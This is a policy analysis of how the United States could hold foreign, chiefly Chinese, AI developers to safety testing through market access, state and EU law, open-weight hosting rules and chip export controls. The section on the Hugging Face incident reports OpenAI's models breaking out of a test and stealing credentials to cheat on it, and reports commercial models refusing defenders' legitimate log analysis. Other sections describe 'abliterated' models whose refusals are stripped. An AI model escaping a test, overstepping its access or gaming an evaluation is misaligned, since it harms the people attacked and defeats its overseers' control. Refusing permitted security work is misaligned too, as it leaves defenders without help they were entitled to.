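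The Commerce Department had an easier time with Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In June 2024 it banned Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans and, after a grace period, from sending them updates. Within weeks, the company announced it would close its American business. Kaspersky's customers could switch to another antivirus product with little trouble, while many TikTok users would have lost an audience. But the ban was based on Russian control over the company, so it is a precedent for excluding a supplier from a hostile country and offers little evidence of how a company would respond to a failed safety test.

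### A developer that refuses testing

A hypothetical Chinese developer sells chat subscriptions and charges other firms to call its model from their software. It has no American office, and its servers are in Asia. In this scenario, Congress has made testing a condition of offering a frontier model to American users, and the developer refuses to take part.

1. The testing body can ask for access, but it cannot enter the developer's offices or force its engineers to testify. Its staff can still open an account and test the model as customers. They might find dangerous capabilities that way, but only after release, and they could not switch off the safeguards to see what the model can do without them.

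2. The regulator can declare the model non-compliant, and the Justice Department can ask a federal court for a fine and an order to stop selling. The court has jurisdiction because of the American sales. The developer probably does not appear, and it loses by default.

3. The government can try to seize money that American companies owe the developer, such as subscription payments an app store has not yet passed on. This might amount to a few weeks of revenue, and after the first seizure the developer would collect its money elsewhere.

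4. If the statute allows it, the regulator can order app stores to remove the app, payment firms to stop processing subscriptions, and American cloud companies to stop offering the model. The TikTok law would not clearly do for this purpose. Apart from TikTok itself, it covers apps on which users generate, share and view content, and a chatbot that answers one person at a time is a poor fit. American businesses would mostly stop using the model at this point, because their own lawyers would tell them to.

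5. The developer can keep its website running. A court might have the American company that manages .com addresses disable the site's address, but the developer could move to a Chinese one. The United States has no routine system for making internet providers block foreign websites, so determined users could still reach the model and pay through a reseller abroad.

The developer would lose most of its American revenue, which may or may not persuade it to comply. It could keep offering the same untested model in other countries.

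Italy has already been through part of this sequence. In January 2025 its privacy regulator asked the Chinese lab DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but people in Italy could still reach the website. About a year later DeepSeek gave Italy's competition authority binding commitments to warn users about false answers, so it evidently still cared about the Italian market.

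### Would the state laws cover it?

Until Congress passes a testing statute, this developer would face only the state laws in California and, from January 2027, New York and Illinois. These laws apply regardless of a developer's nationality, but only above their threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

Outsiders can roughly estimate training compute by multiplying a model's active parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, then by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model, released in December 2024. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the state threshold and one-third of the 10²⁵ that Anthropic proposes. Newer Chinese models have probably used more. But many developers do not publish the figures needed for this estimate, and a state attorney general has no way to inspect a data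 centre in China.

Most of the duties, and the fines, also apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Alibaba and ByteDance have far more revenue than that, so they would be large developers if they trained a big enough model. The start-up Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reported revenue of about 312 million yuan (some $43 million) for 2024. It would have needed more than ten times that to qualify, though its sales have probably grown since. DeepSeek's position is less clear because its founder also controls a hedge fund, whose revenue might count toward the threshold as an affiliate's.

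The state laws are therefore most likely to miss the kind of company in the example, a capable start-up with no American office. Even if a law did cover such a company, the state would have to show minimum contacts, could seek only $1 million for a first violation and would struggle to collect it. None of the three laws requires app stores or payment firms to cut off a developer that ignores the law.

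### How China opened its auditors' files

The threat of exclusion from US markets has gotten American inspectors access to records in China at least once. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States, including foreign auditors. China refused full inspections for more than a decade, citing state secrecy and national sovereignty, while Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York.

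The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could not inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not fully inspect auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong. The SEC began naming the companies at risk a few months later.

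China signed an agreement in August 2022 that let the PCAOB choose which auditors and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the staff involved. Its inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn examining KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found serious deficiencies in seven of eight audits. In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding against China, and Congress shortened the three-year period to two in case access broke down again. A year later the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms $7 million in total because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

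The threat was credible because the SEC could carry it out in New York without any help from China. The Act also left the SEC little choice once the PCAOB had made its determinations, whereas the TikTok law let the president judge the sale himself. More than 200 Chinese companies, together worth hundreds of billions of dollars, were listed in the United States, and the Chinese government wanted most of them to stay. The condition for staying was also clear, because it depended only on whether the inspectors could see the files.

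The result may be somewhat different with AI, for two reasons. First, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York exchange, so some of the most politically sensitive companies were already leaving before inspections began. The labs that most need inspection might do the same. Second, a Chinese lab that earns most of its money at home has less to lose than a company that depends on American investors, and its model weights are more valuable to a rival than old audit papers. The threat would work best on labs that have many American business customers or plan to raise money in New York. For those labs, testing in Hong Kong or another place both sides accept might make it easier to agree on access.

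### The European Union's version

The EU AI Act already applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Before doing so, a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU to keep the technical documents and answer the European Commission's questions. Developers of free, open-source models do not need a representative unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

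The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model for testing and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The representative makes it easier to deliver questions and legal papers, but the developer is liable for these fines. A representative who thinks the developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Commission why. A developer that never appoints a representative is in much the same position as the Chinese seller in the example.

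The duties on new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market have until August 2027. Four months of enforcement is too short for a contested case to go through the Commission and the courts, so the Act is better evidence that a government can claim authority over foreign developers than that it can enforce that authority.

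### What trade law requires

An American testing rule would also have to comply with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Where a country has agreed to open a service to foreign suppliers, it generally has to treat them no worse than its own companies and must not favour one foreign country over another. Paid access to an AI model would probably count as a service, though governments could dispute whether US commitments from the 1990s cover it. A rule that gives every developer the same thresholds, tests and waiting time would be fairly easy to defend. The rule would be harder to defend if the testing body accepted applications only from companies with a US office, or if an exemption in practice benefited only American labs.

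The United States lost part of a similar dispute in 2005, after Antigua challenged its restrictions on foreign gambling websites. WTO judges accepted that the restrictions protected public morals, but the United States could not show that it applied them evenly, because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A safety rule with exceptions for American labs would invite the same objection. A rule aimed only at China would have to rely on the national security exception, and governments disagree about how broad that exception is. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing. China could still retaliate against American companies without waiting for a ruling.

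## Why open-weight models escape a rule on market access

A foreign lab that publishes its model's weights may have no American sales to lose, so the threat of exclusion from the market gives it little reason to comply. Some labs also sell access to the same model, but cutting off that revenue would leave the weights available to download. A rule about open-weight models therefore has to bind the Americans who store, host or use them.

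### From a Chinese lab to an American product

Suppose a lab in Hangzhou uploads a model's weights to Hugging Face, an American company that runs a public repository of AI models. The lab would probably also upload them to a Chinese repository, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Congress could require Hugging Face to refuse or remove any frontier model that has not passed an American test, but that would affect only Hugging Face's copy.

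A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary external drive. Congress could forbid Americans to download it, but officials would have to find the people who did one at a time, and many would have used a foreign site. Copies also spread quickly. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, describes the loss of control over released weights as permanent. People can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on private systems that nobody monitors.

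Running a model of this size takes several expensive chips, so many businesses pay a cloud company that has loaded the weights onto its own machines. Amazon and Microsoft both offered DeepSeek's R1 within two weeks of its release in January 2025. This kind of host is the easiest party to regulate, since it knows which models it offers and can switch one off for all its customers. A cloud company that only rents out chips usually doesn't know what its customers run on them. The need for a host also shrinks over time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

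Users can also train the model further on their own data, compress it to fit a smaller machine, or merge it with another model. Some remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and many of these "abliterated" versions are available on Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A US court can reach an American who does this but not an anonymous uploader abroad. A host that blocked the original file by its digital fingerprint would miss the altered version.

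An open-weight model may end up in a product whose users have never heard of the model's developer. Anysphere built the main model in its Cursor coding tool on a base model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support. Both are American companies that could be fined. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, which covers a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two House committees, also names DoorDash as a user of Chinese models.

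That report found that Chinese models were widespread in the American economy but could not determine how widespread. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face estimated that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though, because one company may download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while automated software downloads the same files repeatedly.

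### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) made a similar comparison with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

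AISI tested only cyber skills. GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had it attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and the network had no active defenders.

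| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months, against 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware | General capability | Just over 4 months |
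| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |

These figures do not show the gap closing steadily. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly between October and May, and its October estimate of the cyber gap is at the upper end of AISI's range for July, though the two organisations use different tests. AISI's comparison also includes no closed models released after February 2026. Two closed models released in April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

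The lag is roughly how long safeguards on closed models can restrict an ability before somebody can get it from a model without them. Four to seven months is enough to patch a good deal of software, but it is much less useful against a new biological threat, because vaccines and other defences usually take longer.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is the best-known case of a narrowing gap. Kahn reports that it almost equalled the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models much sooner than many expected, and that some suspected Moonshot of training it on those models' outputs. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks for which customers pay Anthropic.

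Kimi K3 seems to have narrowed the commercial gap with the leading American models more than the gap in cyberattack ability. In a joint cyber test by AISI and CAISI, it beat GLM-5.2 but finished well behind the American models, according to The Decoder. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop exploits, so its weaker result came from a lack of ability.

An earlier Moonshot model shows how a compute threshold can miss a capable open model. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and gives it a capability score of 148. GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier, scored 150 and took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, so a host told to block untested models above the threshold could still offer Kimi K2.5.

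### Duties for hosts and businesses

Congress could bar American repositories and cloud companies from offering a frontier model until it passed the national test. The testing body could download the weights itself, without the developer's cooperation. If it published a list of models that had passed, hosts could comply fairly cheaply. The rule would cover much of the business use in the United States, but not people who download the weights from a foreign site and run them privately. They could have the model weeks before testing finished.

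The body would need to judge open models differently. A closed model might pass because its developer monitors users and filters dangerous requests, but a developer can't do that for copies people run themselves once the weights are public. AISI also notes that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse. The body would therefore have to test what an open model can do with its refusals removed, and the model could fail even if a closed model with the same abilities passed. The body would have to apply the same test to American open-weight models, or the rule would look like protectionism.

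A rule could require businesses that deploy models to use only tested ones, or at least to disclose which model they built on. Airbnb would comply but a ransomware gang would not, so the rule would protect customers from faulty products much better than it would protect the public from attackers, who are a large part of the reason for a frontier standard.

Compliance could also be expensive for businesses that had to give up a cheap model. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. No general federal duty on hosts or deployers was in force in December 2026.

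### Bans on government use

On 24 July 2026 the US Homeland Security secretary ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The department did not make the order public until October. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' tools built with DeepSeek's models. It does not cover military or intelligence systems, and private citizens may still download and run DeepSeek, according to TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

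The department's main worry was that employees' prompts would end up on servers in China. That is a good reason to ban DeepSeek's app, but a contractor who runs the weights on an American server sends no data to DeepSeek. The department also warned that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which would be a risk on any server, but the research it cited concerned the iPhone app. The order excludes a developer because of where it is based and how it handles data, and passing a safety test would not get it readmitted.

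*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals from the autumn that would go further. The China FIREWALL Act would ban federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern" and of software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would require the Defense Department to prohibit models associated with ten named developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, as well as "derivative models". These include further-trained, compressed or merged versions, and models trained substantially on a banned model's outputs. If the vendor shared the weights, a buyer could compare them to find modified versions of a banned model, but a model trained on another's outputs may carry little trace of it.

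The House chairmen would extend the restrictions to federal contract work and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Congress had not released the final defence bill by early December, so it was unclear whether the bill would include section 1651.

Bans on government use raise few free-speech problems, because a government can generally choose its own software. They can also affect the wider market, since a company that sells to both public and private customers may not want to maintain two versions. But they don't apply to criminals or to businesses with no federal customers. They also strain diplomatic relations. China's commerce ministry called the DeepSeek order discriminatory and urged Washington to use the two countries' AI dialogue instead, according to The Korea Times'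 *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026).

### A ban on distribution

A ban on distribution would cover the most people and be the hardest rule to enforce or defend in court. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a similar measure in January 2025, a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology from China. Critics pointed out that anyone who downloaded DeepSeek might face up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

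The Trump administration considered milder options. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying an Axios report, describes discussions of procurement limits, security warnings and the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply. Listing a lab would make it harder for the lab to buy American technology and would deter some customers. But the list restricts exports to a company, so listing alone would not stop an American from downloading files the company had already published.

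The Supreme Court has struck down a restriction on receiving foreign material before. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it overturned a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad, including the *Peking Review*. The emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions also exempts "informational materials" from import bans, and a court would have to decide whether model weights qualify.

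Supporters of a ban could answer that a model does things a magazine can't. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A rule based on a model's tested capability for cyberattacks would fit that reasoning better than one based on the developer's nationality. But a court may still ask what the ban achieves if the same files remain available abroad, a weakness the TikTok law did not have.

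China may restrict the open publication of model weights before the United States does. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on advanced AI models and required companies to register covered exports in the meantime. The proposed thresholds include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a top-ten place on relevant leaderboards (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The rules would not cover access sold through an app or a paid connection. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If publishing the weights counts, China's best models could end up available only as services, which an American market rule can exclude, though weights already published would remain in circulation.

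### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Safeguards on American models can also push users towards open ones. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face and stole credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

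Hugging Face later said that it had tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work (Fortune, 2026). On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack (Sherman, 2026: *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). According to OpenAI, the models had broken out of a test and were looking for information to help them cheat on it.

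The refusals came from company policy, but a national standard that required strong safeguards could make them more common. A testing body that counted only harmful answers would give a better score to a model that refused defenders' requests, so it should also measure how often a model refuses legitimate security work. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that places fewer restrictions on vetted defenders, according to Open Source For You (2026), but this helps only if a company joins before it needs the access.

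This is one incident at a company that has unusual expertise and its own hardware, and its business depends on open models. Hugging Face says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own machines, partly to avoid sending stolen credentials outside their organization. A good enough American open model would serve this purpose, but the House chairmen's report concluded that the United States has too few that match the Chinese ones on price and performance.

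### The case for open publication

Supporters argue that open models keep the market competitive. A customer can run one without paying for a subscription, and nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost two models overnight in June because of a government order. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that regulators should not let the big labs form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American labs called for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting them on price.

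Both accept that the labs' safety worries are at least partly genuine. The labs' commercial motive is a good reason not to let them write the rules, but the risk can still be real. AISI, which has no model to sell, reaches a similar view of what people can do with published weights.

AISI also says that some safety research, including some of its own, needs the weights. Supporters of abliterated models make a similar claim for removing refusals, but Catherine Flick, a technology ethicist at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the likely harm outweighs the benefit. Giving weights only to vetted researchers would be safer than publishing them, but the weights could still leak, as LLaMA's did.

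The defence argument is stronger, but attackers get the same tools. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet shipped to users and turn them into working one-click attacks, for about $1,000 per release. Better access programmes would weaken the case for open publication, because large companies could get what they need from a closed model while most criminals could not. Small organisations, and those in countries that American labs don't serve, would still depend on open models.

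### Models built for a foreign government

A rule on market access does not cover a model that a foreign government builds for its own use. A military lab that trains a model to find weaknesses in other countries' power grids has no reason to sell it in the United States or publish it. That leaves no American host or customer to regulate, and American testers may not know the model exists. Kahn points out that such a model could still pose a catastrophic risk to people everywhere.

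A government can also build on a published model. In 2024, Chinese researchers with military ties described a chatbot for military use that they had built on Meta's Llama. A U.S. rule on what American labs may publish could make this harder, but China now has strong open models of its own.

Governments are reluctant to apply civilian rules to their own military systems. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an American standard did the same, Washington would have a weak basis for demanding to inspect a Chinese military model. Washington could instead try to restrict the chips used to train one, or negotiate mutual limits with Beijing.

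## Chips, cloud computing and model access as leverage over foreign developers

A developer that sells nothing in the United States may still depend on American suppliers. US companies design most of the chips that train frontier models, and the factories that make those chips use American tools. Some developers also rent computing power from cloud companies or use American models to improve their own. The US government can therefore put pressure on a foreign developer through its suppliers, which usually have much more to lose from an American penalty than the developer does.

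### The foreign direct product rule

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and a chip can go from Taiwan to China without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rule lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate that sale anyway. BIS has several versions of the rule for different products and buyers.

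1. BIS looks at how the factory made the chip. A chip counts as a "direct product" if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose major equipment does. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so the rule can cover a chip even if its designer and manufacturer are both foreign.

2. The chip must exceed a threshold for processing performance. The thresholds catch AI chips and leave out the ones in phones.

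3. The supplier has to consider where the chip is going. The rule covers shipments to China and several other countries, and shipments to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by ordering through an office in Singapore. It applies if the supplier knows the destination or ought to know it.

4. If the rule applies, the supplier needs a licence before it ships. BIS can refuse, approve the sale, or approve it with conditions.

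5. A supplier that ships without a licence risks a civil fine of about $375,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is higher. A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also cut the supplier off from American technology, which TSMC would fear more than any fine, because its factories could not run for long without American parts and software.

Suppliers take the rule seriously. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in September 2020, after BIS applied a version of the rule to Huawei. The disk-drive maker Seagate kept selling to Huawei and paid a $300 million penalty in 2023. But a supplier may not know who the real customer is. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC stopped supplying another Chinese customer that had apparently ordered the chip.

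The controls also depend on allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and China cannot legally buy them. The Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants that still resist some of the restrictions.

### Denial and conditional supply

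Supplying chips, cloud computing or model access gives a foreign developer a reason to comply with a safety standard only if the supply is conditional, so that the developer must do something in return, such as letting an outside body test its models. A policy of denial gives no such reason, because a rival gets no chips whatever it does. US controls on China are mostly denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bars Nvidia's best chips, Blackwell and Rubin, from China however carefully a Chinese lab tests its models.

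The most ambitious design for conditional supply was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It let companies in the United States and 18 close allies buy chips fairly freely and kept the ban on sales to China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes. Most countries fell between these two groups. Each of them could import the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips by 2027, and could double that by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Data-centre operators could get more if they met standards for physical security and cybersecurity and reported to BIS. The rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

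Some of these conditions overlapped with a safety standard, since secure data centres make model weights harder to steal, but none required developers to test models for dangerous abilities. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would burden American firms and offend the countries in the middle group, which included friendly countries such as India and Israel. Fortune's *OpenAI's Stargate plans to sell 'democratic AI' to the world* describes OpenAI's overseas data-centre programme as a possible way to get the company's best models and Nvidia's chips, probably with significant conditions.

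Because the rule never took full effect, the best evidence on conditional supply comes from individual deals. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, used Huawei equipment and held shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it sold the shares and agreed to remove the equipment, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. G42 had no equally good supplier elsewhere, and its government wanted close ties with Washington, whereas China's government wants the country's leading labs to stop depending on American chips.

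Altman's forum would reward those who follow its rules with access to American technology, but he controls only part of that access. OpenAI can offer accounts on its own models, while BIS decides on chip exports and can also cut off foreign users of a model, as its June order to Anthropic showed. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) reports that Altman told G7 leaders that US law would govern OpenAI. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

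*OpenAI asks the US to lead global standards for self-improving AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that by September the company was proposing something looser, technical standards that "would not be licenses" and that each government could choose whether to adopt. Since adoption would be voluntary, it would be hard to justify withholding access from a government that declined.

The offer would also be worth more to some countries than to others. Kenya has no frontier lab, so it might accept rules to let its banks and hospitals keep using the best models. A Chinese lab that competes with those models would be more interested in the chips.

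### Chip controls on China in late 2026

The main exception to denial has been the H200, an Nvidia chip two generations behind the company's best. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales could not reduce the supply for American customers or exceed half the quantity shipped to them. Buyers had to screen their own customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25% tariff. The conditions did not require anyone to test the models that buyers trained.

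Reuters reported that the US had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Three people told The Information that the head of BIS had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But Beijing restricted imports to steer demand toward Chinese chips. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

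The difference greatly affects how long training takes. Running together at 40% of their peak speed, 600,000 H200s could perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about five days. A company with 10,000 would need almost ten months.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them and related products there in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that an expert at Georgetown University attributed the weak trade before the halt to China largely refusing to take delivery.

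Several bills would tighten the controls. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check where their chips are. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI supports a bipartisan push in Congress to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Congress could include some of these measures in the annual defence bill, which is unfinished.

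### How much computing power each side has

No public register records who owns the world's AI chips, so estimates of ownership rely on company plans, customs data and counts of known data centres. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues for tighter controls and cites two studies by others. Anthropic's head of national security gave the Senate an earlier comparison in testimony published in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025).

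| Estimate | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Location of known AI computing clusters | About 75% of performance in the US, 15% in China |
| Chhabra, December 2025 | Number of AI chips produced | About 100 US-designed chips for each Chinese one |
| Study cited by Anthropic, May 2026 | Huawei's total computing output against Nvidia's | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Study cited by Anthropic, May 2026 | Computing power available to each country if the US tightens controls | About 11 to 1 |

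All four estimates show a large American lead, but they are not very consistent with each other. Chhabra also estimated that the best US-designed chips are about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. Combined with his hundredfold difference in numbers, that would make Chinese output about 0.25% of American output, far below the 4% that Anthropic cited for Huawei alone five months later. Epoch AI's figures covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and they count chips by location, so a data centre in Malaysia that works for ByteDance doesn't count as Chinese. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and would benefit commercially from the policy it recommends.

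The 11-to-1 figure depends on tighter controls that the US had not adopted when Anthropic cited it, so it is a poor measure of the current gap. China's position depends heavily on how many American chips its labs can buy, smuggle or rent.

### Renting chips in another country

A developer doesn't need to own chips to train a model on them. Suppose a Malaysian company buys Nvidia servers and rents them to a Chinese lab. The lab's engineers in China can send their code and data over the internet, start the training run and download the finished weights, while the chips stay in Malaysia. Anthropic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models this way in South-East Asia. It adds that export law at the time covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

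On 16 November BIS issued an interim rule to close this route by limiting the sale of advanced chips to foreign data centres that plan to offer Chinese companies remote access. Like the foreign direct product rule, it places the penalty on suppliers who want to keep buying or selling American technology. Tencent's president said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, though Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips.

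The data centre's owner could still conceal who the customer is, or rent to a local company that passes the capacity on. BIS would find either hard to detect. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but this would help only when the provider is American.

Conditions are easier to enforce on cloud access than on chip sales. BIS can't get a chip back once a buyer has it, but a cloud company can suspend an account the same day. The provider can also see roughly how much computing a customer uses, so it could tell when a training run crossed a threshold and ask for the test results before allowing more. It could not easily tell whether the lab had tested the right model or would train it further on its own machines.

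### Model access and distillation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in China. In September 2025, Anthropic also banned companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Chhabra told the Senate that no other frontier company had done this. The companies mostly set these policies themselves, so they can change them without asking a regulator.

Distillation makes the restrictions easier to get round. A lab opens multiple accounts, perhaps under false names or through resellers, and sends the American model many prompts about the skill it wants, such as writing software. It saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The lab can do this without seeing the American model's weights or knowing how it was trained. It still needs a good model to start from and enough chips for the extra training, which is why Anthropic argues that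 chip controls would also limit distillation.

Offering a Chinese lab access to a model in exchange for safety testing could make the lab a stronger competitor, because the access would let it collect more answers to train on. If the provider restricted access enough to prevent this, the offer would be worth little to the lab. This problem does not arise with a bank that wants to use a chatbot.

The evidence on distillation, smuggling and overseas training is much stronger for some than for others, although American officials and companies often present them together as Chinese cheating. Smugglers have certainly moved banned chips. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, some of them bound for China. Federal prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting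 $2.5 billion of servers to China, though the charges alone do not prove that they did so. Neither case shows which models anyone trained on the chips.

US officials and news reports have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on banned Blackwell chips. The Indian Express reports that a study from November found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest the same thing. If the method is sound, these patterns are better evidence than an anonymous official's claim, because anyone can examine the weights. But they can at most identify the type of chip, not whether a smuggler brought it into China or the lab rented it legally in another country.

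The distillation claims rest mainly on records that only the American companies hold, so outsiders can't check their figures. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. DeepSeek has denied training its R1 model on OpenAI's answers, though it acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some. Many developers train on text written by other models, so the question is how much a lab copied deliberately and how much that improved its model. A House committee unanimously approved a bill on distillation in the spring.

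### Ways around the controls

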